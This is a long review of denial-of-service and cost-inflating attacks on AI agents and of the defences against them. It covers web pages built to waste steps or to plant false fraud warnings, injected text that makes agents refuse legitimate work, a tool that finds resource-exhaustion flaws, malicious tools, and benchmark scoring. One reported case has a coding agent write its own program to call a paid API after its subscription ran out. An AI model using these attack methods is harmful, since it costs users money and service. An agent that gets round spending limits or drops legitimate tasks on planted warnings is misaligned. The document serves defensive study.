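Suppose an agent needs nine steps to book a flight and its host allows 15. A cluttered page shows a cookie notice, a hotel offer and a list of similar fares. A page built to waste steps shows a pop-up that mentions the traveller's route and reappears after every click. A page built to stop the agent shows a false notice that the booking is fraudulent. The figures below are invented, but each outcome follows one of the mechanisms above.

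| Page | Steps used | Result | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merely cluttered | 12 | A booking, possibly at the wrong fare | Slightly higher |
| Built to waste steps | 15, of which 10 on the pop-up | No booking, stopped by the host | Higher |
| Built to stop the agent | 4 | No booking, with a plausible explanation | Lower |

With 15 steps, the agent can lose up to six to the pop-up and still finish, so that attack succeeds only if it uses more than 40% of the steps. The false notice has to work only once, and it makes the run use fewer resources than usual, so an alarm that watches only for high resource use would miss it.

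### Telling an attack from poor design

Running the same booking several times without the pop-up would show whether the pop-up caused the failure, but not whether anyone intended it, because a badly designed page could produce the same result.

If people also get stuck on a page, poor design is a more likely explanation than an attack. The cause may still be accidental when only agents get stuck. In the RealGUINoise study, the noise was ordinary clutter, and human testers completed the noisy tasks they tried within the ten steps that the agents had.

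Content aimed specifically at agents would be stronger evidence. Zhang, Yu and Yang's pop-ups included a hidden description for agents that read the page's accessibility data, which contains labels for people who can't see the images. Such labels are normal, but one that gives an instruction unrelated to the image is suspicious. A page that shows a warning only to agents is also suspicious. The agent or its user could check the supposedly fraudulent booking with the airline. A false warning could still be a mistake, so a pattern across many pages, or wording that changes whenever a defence blocks it, would be stronger evidence than a single case.

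Some designs are manipulative without being attacks on agents. Ma and colleagues note that apps commonly put emotional labels on "decline" buttons to influence people. A shop that uses these labels may also derail an agent, but this is an availability attack only if the shop intends it.

### Do more capable models resist better?

Capability helps more against some of these effects than others. The newer models in the browser tests ignored pop-ups that would probably have fooled many models from 2024, but agents running on GPT-5.5 still failed tasks because of ordinary clutter. In the tests of irrelevant text, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best average score on clean tasks, 77.8 compared with 72.0 for gpt-oss-120b. With hard negatives, its score fell to 48.0, slightly below gpt-oss-120b's 50.2.

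A model trained to be cautious may be easier to stop. Shafran and colleagues compared their results with DecodingTrust, a benchmark that ranks models on toxicity, privacy and other aspects of safety. Of the three 7-billion-parameter models they compared, Llama-2-7B was rated the most trustworthy overall and was the easiest to block. This is weak evidence of a general rule, because the comparison covers only three old models and the ranking used a related version of one of them.

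A newer paper on agents, *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026), reaches a similar conclusion. It examines injected text that makes agents refuse legitimate work, and finds that putting caution first backfires most in models that are otherwise robust. An agent that dismissed every warning would avoid this problem but would also ignore real dangers. The paper proposes labelling each warning with how trustworthy its source is, and having the agent verify the risk before it abandons the task. In the booking example, the agent would have to confirm the alleged fraud with a source other than the page that reported it.

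## How common are missing limits in real agent software?

Attacks that prolong a run do the most damage when nothing outside the model stops the run. Researchers set the caps in the experiments described so far, so those results can't show how often real software has no cap. Three surveys have searched published code for missing limits, but they measured different things. One found problems in 80% of its sample, another found problems in 0.7%, and the third found protection in 18%.

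### Requests that fill a disk or use up memory

An agent uses disk space and memory on the machine where its host runs, as well as tokens. Luo, Dai and colleagues, in *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (2026), tested whether a remote user could exhaust these resources just by sending requests. They ranked agents on the code-sharing site GitHub by stars, a rough measure of popularity. They then picked 20 from the top of the list that ran as web services and had been maintained during 2025. Seventeen had more than 10,000 stars.

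The researchers grouped these agents' stored data by when the software releases it: after one turn (a single request and its reply), at the end of the chat session, or never. If the software releases data after each turn, an attacker has to exhaust the machine with a single request. If it keeps data for the session, the data can pile up over many turns, and data it never releases can pile up over any number of sessions.

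One agent, for example, downloads files for tasks such as literature reviews. Its code stops each download after 30 seconds, which limits a file to about 300 MB, and it allows about ten turns per session. Both limits work as intended, but neither caps the total disk space used across sessions, and nothing deletes the files when a session ends. An attacker can keep opening sessions and downloading files until the disk is full. On a 10 GB disk, the size the researchers used when a project stated no minimum, that would take about 34 downloads, or four sessions.

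Agents can run out of memory in similar ways. One agent kept every copy of a web page in memory until the request was complete, so an attacker could crash it by asking it to load the same large page a thousand times. Another added each database result to a history that it cleared only at the end of the session. By default, it didn't send this history to the model, so the model's context limit didn't stop the history from growing.

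To find such flaws, Luo and colleagues built a tool called AgentDoS. It searches an agent's source code for places that write to disk or add data to memory, and discards those that a user can't influence or that have a size check. A language model then writes ordinary requests meant to reach each remaining place. AgentDoS sends them to the running agent, measures the resources used and has the model rewrite the most promising ones. It reports a flaw only if the agent stops responding. Testing took about six hours and $44 in model fees per agent.

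AgentDoS found 36 flaws in 16 of the 20 agents. The table sorts them by resource and by when the software releases it.

| Release | Disk | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one turn | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| At the end of the session | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Never | 14 | 0 | 14 |

The AutoGPT and AgentScope projects account for 13 of the flaws. The tests favoured the attacker in one respect, because each agent had only the minimum hardware its developers recommended, and the researchers offered it files of up to 30 GB. A larger machine would withstand some single requests, but its disk would still eventually fill if the software never deletes its files.

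The true number of flaws may be much higher than the 36 AgentDoS found. The researchers checked 103 randomly chosen places in the code that it hadn't flagged and found two more flaws. They conclude that it detects 94.7% of flaws, or 36 of 38. But those 103 places were only about 5% of the total. If the rest contain flaws at the same rate, AgentDoS missed about 40 and found only about half of all flaws. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that 94.7% is too high.

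Developers told the researchers that they struggle to set limits without breaking legitimate tasks. Because an agent decides for itself what to use later, developers can't easily predict which files it will need, so they tend to keep everything. Logs add to the problem, since in the five best-known agents, 62% of the places that stored data permanently were for developers' records and 38% were for downloads and similar tool results.

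After Luo and colleagues reported the download flaw in AutoGPT, its developers limited each file to 100 MB and each task's folder to 1 GB. AutoGPT now also deletes the folder when the task ends, so files don't accumulate across tasks.

### Loops that no limit covers

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined far more projects but looked only for loops that can keep calling a model or tool without an effective limit. Their sample contained 6,549 Python projects that had at least one GitHub star and were built with one or more of eight common agent frameworks. They excluded tutorials, isolated examples and the frameworks themselves.

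The program IAL-Scan looks for feedback paths, such as the basic agent loop. These are routes through the software that lead from the result of one step back to an earlier step. Searching for ordinary loop commands would miss many of them, because a developer may register a tool in one file and let the framework call it.

IAL-Scan therefore works in several steps:

1. It translates the code, along with the known behaviour of the frameworks, into a graph. The nodes include model calls, tool calls, loops and changes to stored data, and the arrows show which step can lead to which.
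2. It finds groups of nodes in which every node can lead back to every other, since these are the places where execution can repeat.
3. It keeps the groups that use a costly service or make stored data grow.
4. It works out what decides whether the loop continues, and checks whether a limit covers the whole path.

An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count as a limit, because a malicious tool return can keep the model from producing that output.

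A limit on an inner loop may leave the outer loop open. Suppose a writing agent can take at most ten turns, and a second agent reviews its draft and sends it back until it is good enough. The ten-turn limit starts again with each new draft. After R rejections, the writer may have taken up to

10(R + 1)

turns, and nothing limits R. To close the outer loop, the host would have to limit the number of reviews or keep one count of turns across all drafts.

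Hou and colleagues found a related problem in Bisheng, a platform for building agents. One command exits only the inner loop, which handles the model's tool requests, and the outer loop keeps calling the model as long as its replies contain such requests. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, when the model returns an empty reply, the host adds a correction to the history and calls the model again. The code doesn't limit retries, and each one makes the next call longer.

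The first stage of the scan produced 340 candidates in 264 projects. GPT-5.5 then filtered out those that seemed harmless, which left 74. Two researchers read the code for these and confirmed 68 unbounded loops in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. The six false alarms had limits, but in places IAL-Scan couldn't interpret, such as a framework's default settings. Retries accounted for 17 of the confirmed loops, repeated tool calls for 16 and conversations between agents for 14.

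To find loops that IAL-Scan missed, the researchers ran two other methods, a coding agent and a file-by-file check with GPT-5.5, and reviewed what only those methods had flagged. They found seven missed loops, but they checked only the 264 projects in which IAL-Scan already had a candidate, not the other 6,285. The filter's results also varied between runs, with two repeat runs keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops.

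The 47 projects make up 0.7% of the sample, which is best read as a minimum for loops visible in the code. The figure may be low partly because IAL-Scan treats a framework's default step limit as protection when it detects one. It also does not count agents that stay within their limits but make no progress. Because the researchers confirmed the loops by reading code, the results don't show how long any of them would run or what they would cost.

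### Safeguards in tool servers

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues examined servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. They searched the servers' code for keywords suggesting any of four safeguards: limits on the amount of text, the rate of requests, the number of steps or calls, and spending. Two researchers then read each match to check whether the code enforced a limit.

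The first pass covered 3,830 projects but used only the files already collected, typically one per project. It found a working safeguard in 71 projects (1.9%). The second pass took a random sample of 100 projects and searched all the code in the 95 that were still public. It found a safeguard in 17 of them (17.9%, 95% confidence interval 11.5% to 26.8%), including 16 that the first pass had missed.

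Nine of the 95 projects limited steps or calls, seven limited the rate of requests, and five limited the amount of text. Only one limited cost, and none had all four safeguards. The search may have missed limits with unusual names or limits that operators set outside the code.

A missing safeguard in a tool server isn't necessarily a defect. Zhang, Xia and colleagues reported the risk to the maintainers of the protocol's Python toolkit, who closed the report and replied that the host application is responsible for limiting how tool results return to the model's context. A server can limit the size of its own replies, but it normally doesn't know what the user has already spent on the model.

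### Why the three rates can't be compared

The surveys differ in their samples, in what they counted and in how likely they were to find it.

| Survey | Sample | What counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 20 popular web-based agents | A way to make the agent stop responding | Code analysis and live tests | 16 (80%) |
| Hou and colleagues | 6,549 Python agent projects | A loop without an effective limit | Code analysis and manual review | 47 (0.7%) |
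| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | 95 random tool-server projects | A working safeguard | Keyword search and manual review | 17 (18%) |

The last row gives the share of projects that are protected, while the other two give the share that are vulnerable. The last row therefore implies that 82% have no verified safeguard, but this figure isn't comparable to the 80% in the first row because the surveys use different definitions. An agent that stops after 20 steps but never deletes its downloads would be vulnerable by the first definition and free of unbounded loops by the second. A tool server with the same two features would count as protected in the third survey.

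Detection errors also push the results in different directions. Overlooking flaws, as the first two surveys probably did, makes the rate of vulnerable projects too low, while overlooking safeguards makes the rate of unprotected projects too high. In the tool-server survey, searching all the code instead of a few files raised the number of projects with a known safeguard from one to 17 in the same sample of 95.

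The results also depend on which projects each survey sampled. Popular agents tend to have many features, and each feature that stores data could contain a flaw. A project with one star may be much simpler and have no users. All three surveys examined public code, so they provide little evidence about closed commercial agents. Together they show that some widely used software lacks limits, but not what share of the agents now in use lack them.

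### Malicious tools that attack the machine

A cap on model calls can't prevent damage done within a single tool call. *MalTool*, by Hu and colleagues, lists four availability attacks that all work this way, once a user has installed the malicious tool and the agent has chosen it.

A tool can delay an agent by pausing, retrying needlessly or entering an endless loop while the host waits for its answer. A tool that uses up the processor or graphics processor slows other work on the machine, including any model running there. A tool can also encrypt the agent's memory, reference documents or passwords, as ransomware does, leaving only the attacker with the key.

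Hu and colleagues had language models write 100 tools for each of 13 harmful behaviours. Four of these behaviours attack availability, accounting for 400 of the 1,300 tools. The researchers ran every tool in a controlled environment to check that it worked. For example, a tool meant to cause delay had to take longer than a set time to respond. Without these checks, only 2% of the tools that the model Phi-4 wrote to seize the processor worked, so with the checks in place the system kept generating tools until it had 100 that did.

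The researchers also inserted harmful code into 5,727 real tools, which were meant to keep doing their advertised jobs. Making a working malicious tool with commercial models cost between one and four cents on average. Existing scanners missed many of the malicious tools and flagged many harmless ones.

This shows that such tools are easy to produce and hard to screen out, but all of them were made in a laboratory. The study doesn't estimate how many are in circulation, and its pass-or-fail checks don't measure how much the tools would degrade a real agent's work.

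### Runaway agents and large bills

The best-documented cases of runaway spending are accidents. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026, each with a public GitHub report. The largest single loss was about $2,150. The paper also collects 47 related entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature, and sorts all 110 by mechanism into eight groups, none of which is for attacks. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 entries. The other groups cover problems such as hidden costs, growing contexts and several agents drawing on one budget at the same time.

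Khan built the catalogue by searching for terms such as "runaway" and "infinite loop", so it shows that these failures recur but not how common they are. In a separate check of 20 popular projects, chosen without those search terms, 12 had at least one likely case, though only one person classified them.

Users have also reported accidents themselves. In the forum post *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a user reports that a Codex session used up its subscription allowance in July 2026, then wrote its own program to call OpenAI's paid service, which cost $453 in one day. The user had left a key to the paid service in the folder where the agent worked, so the subscription limit didn't limit the total bill. In *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio*, another user blames a large bill in June 2026 on code written by a Google coding agent. That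 code, rather than the agent's own loop, kept calling a paid service when errors occurred.

The evidence for some of the larger sums is weaker. *AI Agents Are Burning Through Bills Overnight* (2026) repeats a developer's statement that one command accidentally ran up about $6,000 in Claude usage overnight. It also mentions a LangChain agent that made 14,000 redundant tool calls and cost $437. The most widely repeated story is of a $47,000 bill that built up over 11 days in 2025. Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* attributes it to two agents that kept asking each other questions, while *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days* (Carpenter, 2026) attributes it to four agents stuck in a retry loop. Both describe an accident, but their explanations conflict.

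In another much-discussed case, an agent tried to join DN42, a hobbyist computer network, in May 2026. Its operator shut it down about a day later. Kelly, who writes for a company that sells spending controls, presents the case as a warning about runaway costs but notes that the story is based on one network operator's account and the agent operator's statements. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone attacked the agent.

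Large bills can also come from stolen access keys. InfoQ (2026) reports that an agent or a leaked key can cost thousands of dollars before anyone notices, because cloud billing alerts run about a day behind spending. Using a stolen key is a deliberate attack, but the thief spends the victim's money directly, without having to interfere with an agent's work.

### Deliberate attempts on the open web

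Google found a website with an instruction that sends AI readers to a page that never finishes loading, because it streams text without end. Google suggests that the author may have hoped to waste resources or cause timeouts, and lists the case among attempts to deter AI agents. The author may therefore be a site owner who wants to keep agents away, but the page is still a deliberate attempt to stall or overcharge any agent that follows the instruction. Google drew on a collection of two to three billion crawled pages a month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

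Security companies report similar aims. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, lists denial of service among the attackers' aims in the prompt injections it detected on real websites. Forcepoint's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* also includes denial of service against AI systems.

Finding planted instructions doesn't show that they work. Khodayari (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, studied many kinds and found that smaller models complied in up to 8% of cases when given plain text. Compliance was lower when the input kept the page's structure.

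There seems to be no public report of a stalled agent or a large bill caused by text or a tool that someone planted for that purpose. This is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, because an attack may produce the same retry loop or unexpected bill as an accident. Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker could also fill most of a server's disk and leave, so that the next ordinary user triggers the failure and appears to have caused it.

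## How does this compare with denial of service against ordinary computers?

Computer scientists have studied denial of service since at least the early 1980s, and most of the attacks on agents closely resemble one described in that work. Identifying the most similar older attack helps in choosing a defence, because a measure that stops a flood of traffic may do nothing against a single misleading web page.

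### Waiting too long for a shared service

Early work on denial of service was about people sharing one computer. Gligor's *A Note on the Denial-of-Service Problem* (1983) gave a general definition for operating systems and traced every case to a dependency between users, where one person's program could run properly only if someone else's program behaved.

*A Formal Specification and Verification Method* (Yu and Gligor, 1988) made the definition more exact. A group of authorised users denies service to another group if it makes the service unavailable for longer than the intended and advertised waiting time. A program can do this by taking all of some resource and not giving it back, even if nothing crashes.

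This definition depends on a promised waiting time. If that time is zero, the service is effectively private and no one can deny it to anyone, while an unlimited waiting time means the service was never promised. Few agents come with a stated waiting time, so unless the task has its own deadline, it is often unclear when a slow agent has failed its user.

Yu and Gligor describe two kinds of harm, in which some users can't make progress or receive incorrect service. These correspond to an agent that never finishes a task and one that finishes it incorrectly. Their definition doesn't cover attacks that leave the result correct but make it more expensive. They also assume that an authorised user causes the harm. This is true of the software customer in *OverServe*, who asks an agent to wait for a job that never ends, but not of a stranger who plants text on a web page.

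### Floods and reflected traffic

In a flood, the attacker sends more requests than the service can handle. In *Denial of Wallet*, Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) ran an old flooding tool on one machine for an hour and triggered more than 130,000 runs of a small program on their own test servers. A plain flood takes a lot of traffic because the attacker has to send every request.

Attackers can reduce that expense by getting other people's servers to send the traffic, as Rossow (2014) describes in *Amplification Hell*. The attacker sends a small request to a public server and gives the victim's address as the sender, so the server sends its much larger reply to the victim. Some time servers, for example, would list the computers that had recently contacted them. An 8-byte request for this list could produce a reply of 100 packets with 440 bytes of data each, which is 5,500 times as much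 data.

Rossow found 14 network protocols that attackers could use in this way, and measured each with

amplification factor = bytes sent to the victim / bytes sent by the attacker.

The average was 557 for all the time servers tested and 4,670 for the worst tenth. Attackers were already using such methods in March 2013, when reflected traffic reached 300 gigabits per second in an attack on the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus.

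Amplification factors for agents usually leave out what the attacker spent, so a factor of 100 doesn't mean that the attack did a hundred times as much damage as it cost. The true ratio might be far higher if one planted page affects many agents, or much lower if the attacker needed hundreds of paid trial runs to write the page.

### Small inputs that cause a lot of work

An attacker can also overload a computer with a modest amount of valid data. Crosby and Wallach did this to hash tables, which programs use to store items and find them quickly, in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (2003). A formula assigns each item to one of many "buckets". Normally the items spread out, and storing n of them takes work roughly proportional to n. If an attacker chooses items that all land in the same bucket, the program has to check each new item against all the earlier ones, and the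 work grows with n².

An attacker who knows the formula can prepare items that collide. Crosby and Wallach needed about an hour of computing time to find colliding strings for two versions of the programming language Perl. Storing 90,000 short strings normally took less than two seconds, but the colliding ones took almost two hours. In another test, they sent chosen packets to Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. At 16 kilobits per second, well below the speed of a dial-up modem, the packets made Bro miss 71% of the traffic it was supposed to inspect.

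Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Sponge Examples*, showing that two inputs of the same length can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. One reason is that models can split inputs of the same length into different numbers of tokens. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" became four tokens, but one typing error turned it into seven, and a string of the same length with slashes between the letters became 16. Unusual input can also make a translation model write a much longer output.

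To find such inputs, the researchers started with random text, measured how much time or energy each sample used, and bred new samples from those that used the most. On one translation model whose inner workings they could see, the resulting inputs raised a graphics processor's energy use to about 41 times the normal level. The same inputs raised energy use to only 1.8 to 2.8 times the normal level on three other translation models. Energy use rose by just 1% to 3% on image classifiers, because they do nearly the same calculations for every picture.

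The researchers also attacked Microsoft's commercial translation service with inputs of only 50 characters. Normal responses took 1 millisecond on average, while the slowest response under attack took 6 seconds, or 6,000 times as long. Some of the translations ran to thousands of characters. According to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, later attacks on translation models made small changes to the input that delayed the end-of-sentence token, which pushed the output towards its maximum length.

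*ThinkTrap*, which searches for short prompts that produce very long replies, builds directly on this work. The puzzles in *OverThink* are less closely related to it, because their effect depends on their meaning, while a sponge example can be gibberish.

### Attacks on the bill

Cloud computing made the customer's budget a target. A company that rents computing power can often absorb a flood of requests by renting more, but it has to pay for the extra capacity. A 2008 blog post by Hoff, cited in *A Comprehensive Review of Denial of Wallet Attacks in Serverless Architectures* (2025), called this "economic denial of sustainability". *Exploiting Cloud Utility Models for Profit and Ruin* (Idziorek and Tannian, 2011) describes an attacker who runs up a cloud customer's bill by consuming its resources over a long period while the site stays online. In a thesis of the same name, Idziorek (2012)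 explains that the provider's terms make customers liable for all computing done in their rented space, whether or not it was done in good faith.

Kelly and colleagues studied serverless computing, in which a provider runs small functions on request and charges for the time each one takes. The provider adds capacity automatically, so a surge in requests raises the bill instead of stopping the service. Their main concern was a slow attacker, which they call a "leech", that keeps making ordinary-looking requests at a rate too low to trigger an alarm. The victim may even think the requests come from new customers and spend money on expanding.

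They estimated that if 1,000 hijacked computers each sent 2,000 requests an hour to a function that shrinks phone photos, the victim's bill would reach roughly $40,000 in a month. That is about 1.4 billion requests, at less than three thousandths of a cent each. The average attacked agent session in *Persistent Billable State* cost 82 cents, as much as about 30,000 of those requests. The prices come from different years and neither figure is a real victim's bill, but the gap is large enough to explain why someone attacking agents doesn't need a network of hijacked computers.

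In 2021, Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded denial-of-wallet attack. Similarly, there now appear to be few, if any, publicly recorded availability attacks on agents.

### The closest relatives

The table matches each older attack with the agent attack it most resembles.

| Older attack | What the attacker spends | What the victim spends | Why the victim does the work | Nearest attack on an agent |
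|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoarding a shared resource | Ordinary use of an account | Waiting time | Users share the resource without adequate quotas | A customer's request to wait for a job that never ends |
| Flooding | Traffic for every request | Bandwidth and processing | The service tries to handle each request | Many long-running prompts to a shared model server |
| Network amplification | A little traffic with a false sender address | Bandwidth | Public servers reply to the address they were given | Planted text that sends many agents to one website |
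| Algorithmic complexity | Preparation and a small amount of data | Processor time | The program is slow on those particular inputs | A planted puzzle or a circle of tools |
| Sponge examples | Queries to find a costly input | Time and energy | The input becomes more tokens or a longer output | A prompt optimised for long replies |
| Denial of wallet | Many cheap requests | Money | The provider adds capacity and charges for it | Padded tool returns that the host keeps |

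Flooding is the weakest match for most of these agent attacks. It relies on volume and usually shows up as a surge in requests. In the ThinkTrap tests, ten prompts a minute overloaded the small server, though an ordinary website would barely notice that much traffic. A poisoned tool return may add no outside requests at all. Network amplification resembles agent attacks more in the size of its amplification than in how it works, because it uses false addresses to send traffic to someone who didn't request it, whereas an agent requests the tool return that harms it.

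Algorithmic complexity attacks are a closer comparison for the effort involved. In both cases, a small, valid input causes a disproportionate amount of work, and that work can even grow along the same curve when a host keeps every tool return. A costly agent attack also resembles denial of wallet, because the provider does the extra work and charges the victim for it.

### What is different about agents

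One authorised request can be enough to attack an agent, because the agent turns it into a long series of model calls. By contrast, Kelly and colleagues' attacker needs a stream of function calls, and Crosby and Wallach had to deliver tens of thousands of colliding items. Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out that a tool return can match the tool's declared format, look relevant and break no content rule, yet still use a lot of computation, which format checks do not limit.

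The attacker may also never contact the victim. Flooding a server requires continuous traffic, but a poisoned web page can be left online for agents to find. The victim then has no suspicious sender to block, though the attacker can't be sure that any agent will visit the page. The operator of a malicious tool has more control, because each call reveals something about the agent's progress and the operator can adjust the next reply to it.

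How much extra work an attack on an agent causes depends on what the model takes the text to mean. A hash table slows down because of how its formula handles the inputs, whatever they mean. An agent makes another call because the last result suggests that it would help. Better judgement can therefore reduce the extra work, which is impossible for a fixed formula. But an attacker can also rely on the agent's good judgement, as with the truthful status tool in *OverServe*.

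The same input may also use different amounts of computation on different runs. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and a small difference early on can send an agent to another page or tool. Crosby and Wallach could work out in advance which strings would collide, but an attacker of agents can only estimate the chance of a run that uses a lot of computation. Defenders face the same uncertainty. One test run that uses little computation doesn't show that a page is safe, and defenders who look only at average use can miss the rare run that uses up a month's allowance.

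### Which older defences still work

Two of the best fixes for denial of service against ordinary computers have no real counterpart for agents. The first is blocking false sender addresses, which Rossow identifies as the root cause of network amplification. Checking the sender wouldn't stop a malicious tool return, because it really does come from the tool the agent called. The second is universal hashing, recommended by Crosby and Wallach, in which the program picks its hash function at random and keeps the choice secret so that an attacker can't prepare collisions. The randomness in a model's output gives no such guarantee, because a convincing reason to continue can work across many different runs.

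**Rate limits** count requests, often by sender. They contained the flood from a single machine in Kelly and colleagues' test, but they would miss an attack that drains resources slowly. An attacker can also get around them by spreading requests across many servers. Rossow calculated that if each of the about 1.45 million vulnerable time servers answered each address only once a second, a victim could still receive 51.7 gigabits per second.

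A public assistant can still rate-limit a customer who sends too many requests. But planted text arrives during one legitimate request, so the limit has to apply to model calls and tool calls within the task. It should also account for prompt size, since ten long prompts can cause more work than a thousand short ones. A careless limit creates a new weakness. Rossow notes that an attacker can use up a victim's allowance with a server, so that the victim's own requests fail. Similarly, an agent that uses up its search quota on an attacker's questions can't run the searches its user needs.

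Timeouts transfer well to individual tools. Yu and Gligor propose starting a timer when a user calls a service and setting it to the maximum waiting time plus the maximum service time. A host can do this for each tool call and stop waiting if the tool hangs. A time limit for a whole agent run is harder to choose, because one legitimate task may take two minutes and another two hours. Timers on individual calls also don't stop a loop of quick calls, and they can't recover money already spent. Serverless functions had timeouts too, commonly five minutes, but an attacker could still make the victim pay for that time repeatedly.

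Quotas transfer best to agents, because the host can enforce them without deciding whether a text is malicious. According to Yu and Gligor, harmful dependency between users most often comes from missing quotas, ways around quotas, and poor handling of what happens at the limit. The equivalents in agent software are a loop with no cap, an inner cap that resets with every draft, and a run that stops without saving its work.

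Older software also shows that a quota has to limit the right quantity. The web server Apache by default accepts at most 100 header fields in a request, too few for quadratic growth to matter. But Crosby and Wallach report a weakness in Linux's table of network routes that let 400 packets a second overload a four-processor server, even though the table had a size limit. For an agent, a cap on the number of calls doesn't limit the size of each call.

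A quota can also change the harm without removing it. Kelly and colleagues warn that timeouts and throttling turn an attack on the victim's finances back into denial of service. A spending limit on an agent has the same effect. This is usually better for the victim, because the loss has a known maximum, but an attacker who only wanted the task to fail still succeeds.

**Proof-of-work puzzles** make a client do some computing before the server starts a computationally heavy task. Crosby and Wallach think this makes sense for operations that are inherently heavy, such as decrypting a secure connection, but not for ones that are slow because of a poor algorithm. Running a large model is inherently heavy, so a public assistant could ask anonymous visitors to solve a puzzle first. This would help little against an attacker willing to solve puzzles to send a few heavy requests.

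When the attack is text planted in a web page, the puzzle would burden the wrong party, because the request comes from the victim's own user and the person who wrote the page has already finished their work. If the agent's model tried to solve the puzzle itself, instead of leaving it to ordinary code, the defence would become another way to make the model think too long.

**Isolation** keeps one user's work from interfering with another's. It follows from Yu and Gligor's first limiting case, in which users share nothing and so can't deny each other service. This protection transfers well to AI agents, since separate machines, accounts and budgets can stop one poisoned agent from slowing other users' agents or spending their money. But isolation doesn't protect the poisoned agent's owner, because the attack arrives in material the agent needs for its task. An agent could avoid the attack by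 reading nothing written by outsiders, but then it couldn't shop, search the web or answer email.

Yu and Gligor also point out that a service's own rules can't always prevent denial of service, because the outcome depends partly on how people use it. They therefore call for "user agreements", such as a requirement to release a resource after using it. A host could set similar rules for tools, for instance that a status check must track a fixed piece of work or that a result must fit within a certain size. An honest developer would probably follow these rules, but the host would have to enforce them against a malicious one. It can check the size of a result far more easily than whether a job will ever finish.

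### Tarpits for hostile agents

The same methods can protect a website or network. A tarpit wastes an attacker's time by keeping it busy with something worthless. Against an agent, it can also waste money, since the operator pays for every page the model reads. A crawler that only copies pages wastes bandwidth and storage, but its operator has no model to pay for.

Mantis, a system that Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese presented in 2024, uses decoy services against agents that try to break into computers. One decoy is a fake file server with endless folders. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, introduced AI Labyrinth in 2025 for crawlers that ignore a site's request to stay out. It leads the crawlers through links to AI-generated pages, which also helps Cloudflare identify the crawlers as bots.

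A tarpit is worth running only if it uses more of the visitor's resources than of its owner's. A site can generate endless folders with little computation, and it can prepare decoy pages in advance and reuse them. The operator of a hostile agent can use the same defences as any other victim, such as a cap on steps or page length. Even then, the tarpit has used up part of the attack's budget.

The harder problem is trapping only the intended visitors. Mantis puts its traps in services that an ordinary visitor has no reason to open, and AI Labyrinth hides its links from people. An honest agent that reads a page's code instead of its visible layout might still follow a hidden link. The endless page that Google found on the open web is less selective, because it could trap any agent that obeys the instruction leading to it. If an intruder runs an agent on a stolen key, even a well-aimed tarpit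 adds to the bill of the key's owner.

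## What do evaluations miss when they count only goal hijacks?

Most tests of agent security measure whether the agent carried out the attacker's task. An agent that stalls, gives up or overspends hasn't carried out that task, so many scoring rules count the run as a failed attack. Research on ordinary denial of service instead measures how long users wait and how much service they lose.

### How the main tests score a run

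*AgentDojo* combines 97 user tasks with attackers' tasks to make 629 test cases. Each task comes with a small program that checks the outcome. Suppose the user wants a summary of the day's appointments, and a planted email tells the agent to send a security code to a stranger. One program checks whether the user got the summary, and another checks whether the agent sent the code. *AgentDojo* doesn't use a language model as the judge, because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

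The two checks give two rates:

attack success rate = runs in which the agent did the attacker's task / all attacked runs

utility under attack = runs in which the agent did the user's task correctly / all attacked runs

If an agent stalls or quits, the attack success rate stays low but utility under attack falls. Debenedetti and colleagues, who built the benchmark, note that utility under attack can measure robustness to denial of service. But if an agent finishes correctly after ten times the usual number of calls, neither rate reflects the extra calls.

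The only costs in the paper are for running the tests on GPT-4o, about $35 for the 629 attacked cases and $4 for the 97 clean tasks. That is 5.6 cents per attacked run and 4.1 cents per clean run. The attacked cases repeat some tasks more often than others, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the attacks.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests a much shorter part of a run. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each test begins just after the agent receives a poisoned tool return and covers what the agent does next. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool and, in data-theft cases, also sends the data on. It fails if the agent answers the user without calling the tool.

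The main InjecAgent score excludes outputs as invalid if they have the wrong format, contain nothing useful or needlessly call the user's tool again. This prevents a model from looking secure just because its outputs are faulty. The exclusion makes sense for measuring hijacks, but it also leaves out needless repeat calls, which are how a loop begins.

Agent Security Bench, which covers a wider range of attacks and defences, counts any call to an attacker's tool as a success, even if the tool does something harmless, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections*. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes two attack scores in WASP, a test for web agents. One counts runs in which the agent turns to the attacker's task at any point, and the other counts runs in which it completes that task. The first score captures some wasted effort, but it counts a run with one stray step the same as a run in which the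 agent never returns to its work.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who adapt over multiple turns, with a maximum of 5 to 20 depending on the attack. Its 644 cases cover five kinds of attack, such as planting false memories or gradually steering a shopping agent away from low prices and towards a favoured brand. All five are meant to make the agent do something the attacker chose, and none is meant only to stop it. The two main measures are the attack success rate and the average number of turns a successful attack needs.

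For three of the five kinds of attack, AgentLAB also includes ordinary tasks to measure normal performance, but the main results don't include completion rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an attack success rate of 0% when the attacker tried to add a malicious task to the user's own. This is a strong result against hijacking, but it doesn't show how often the agent completed the user's task.

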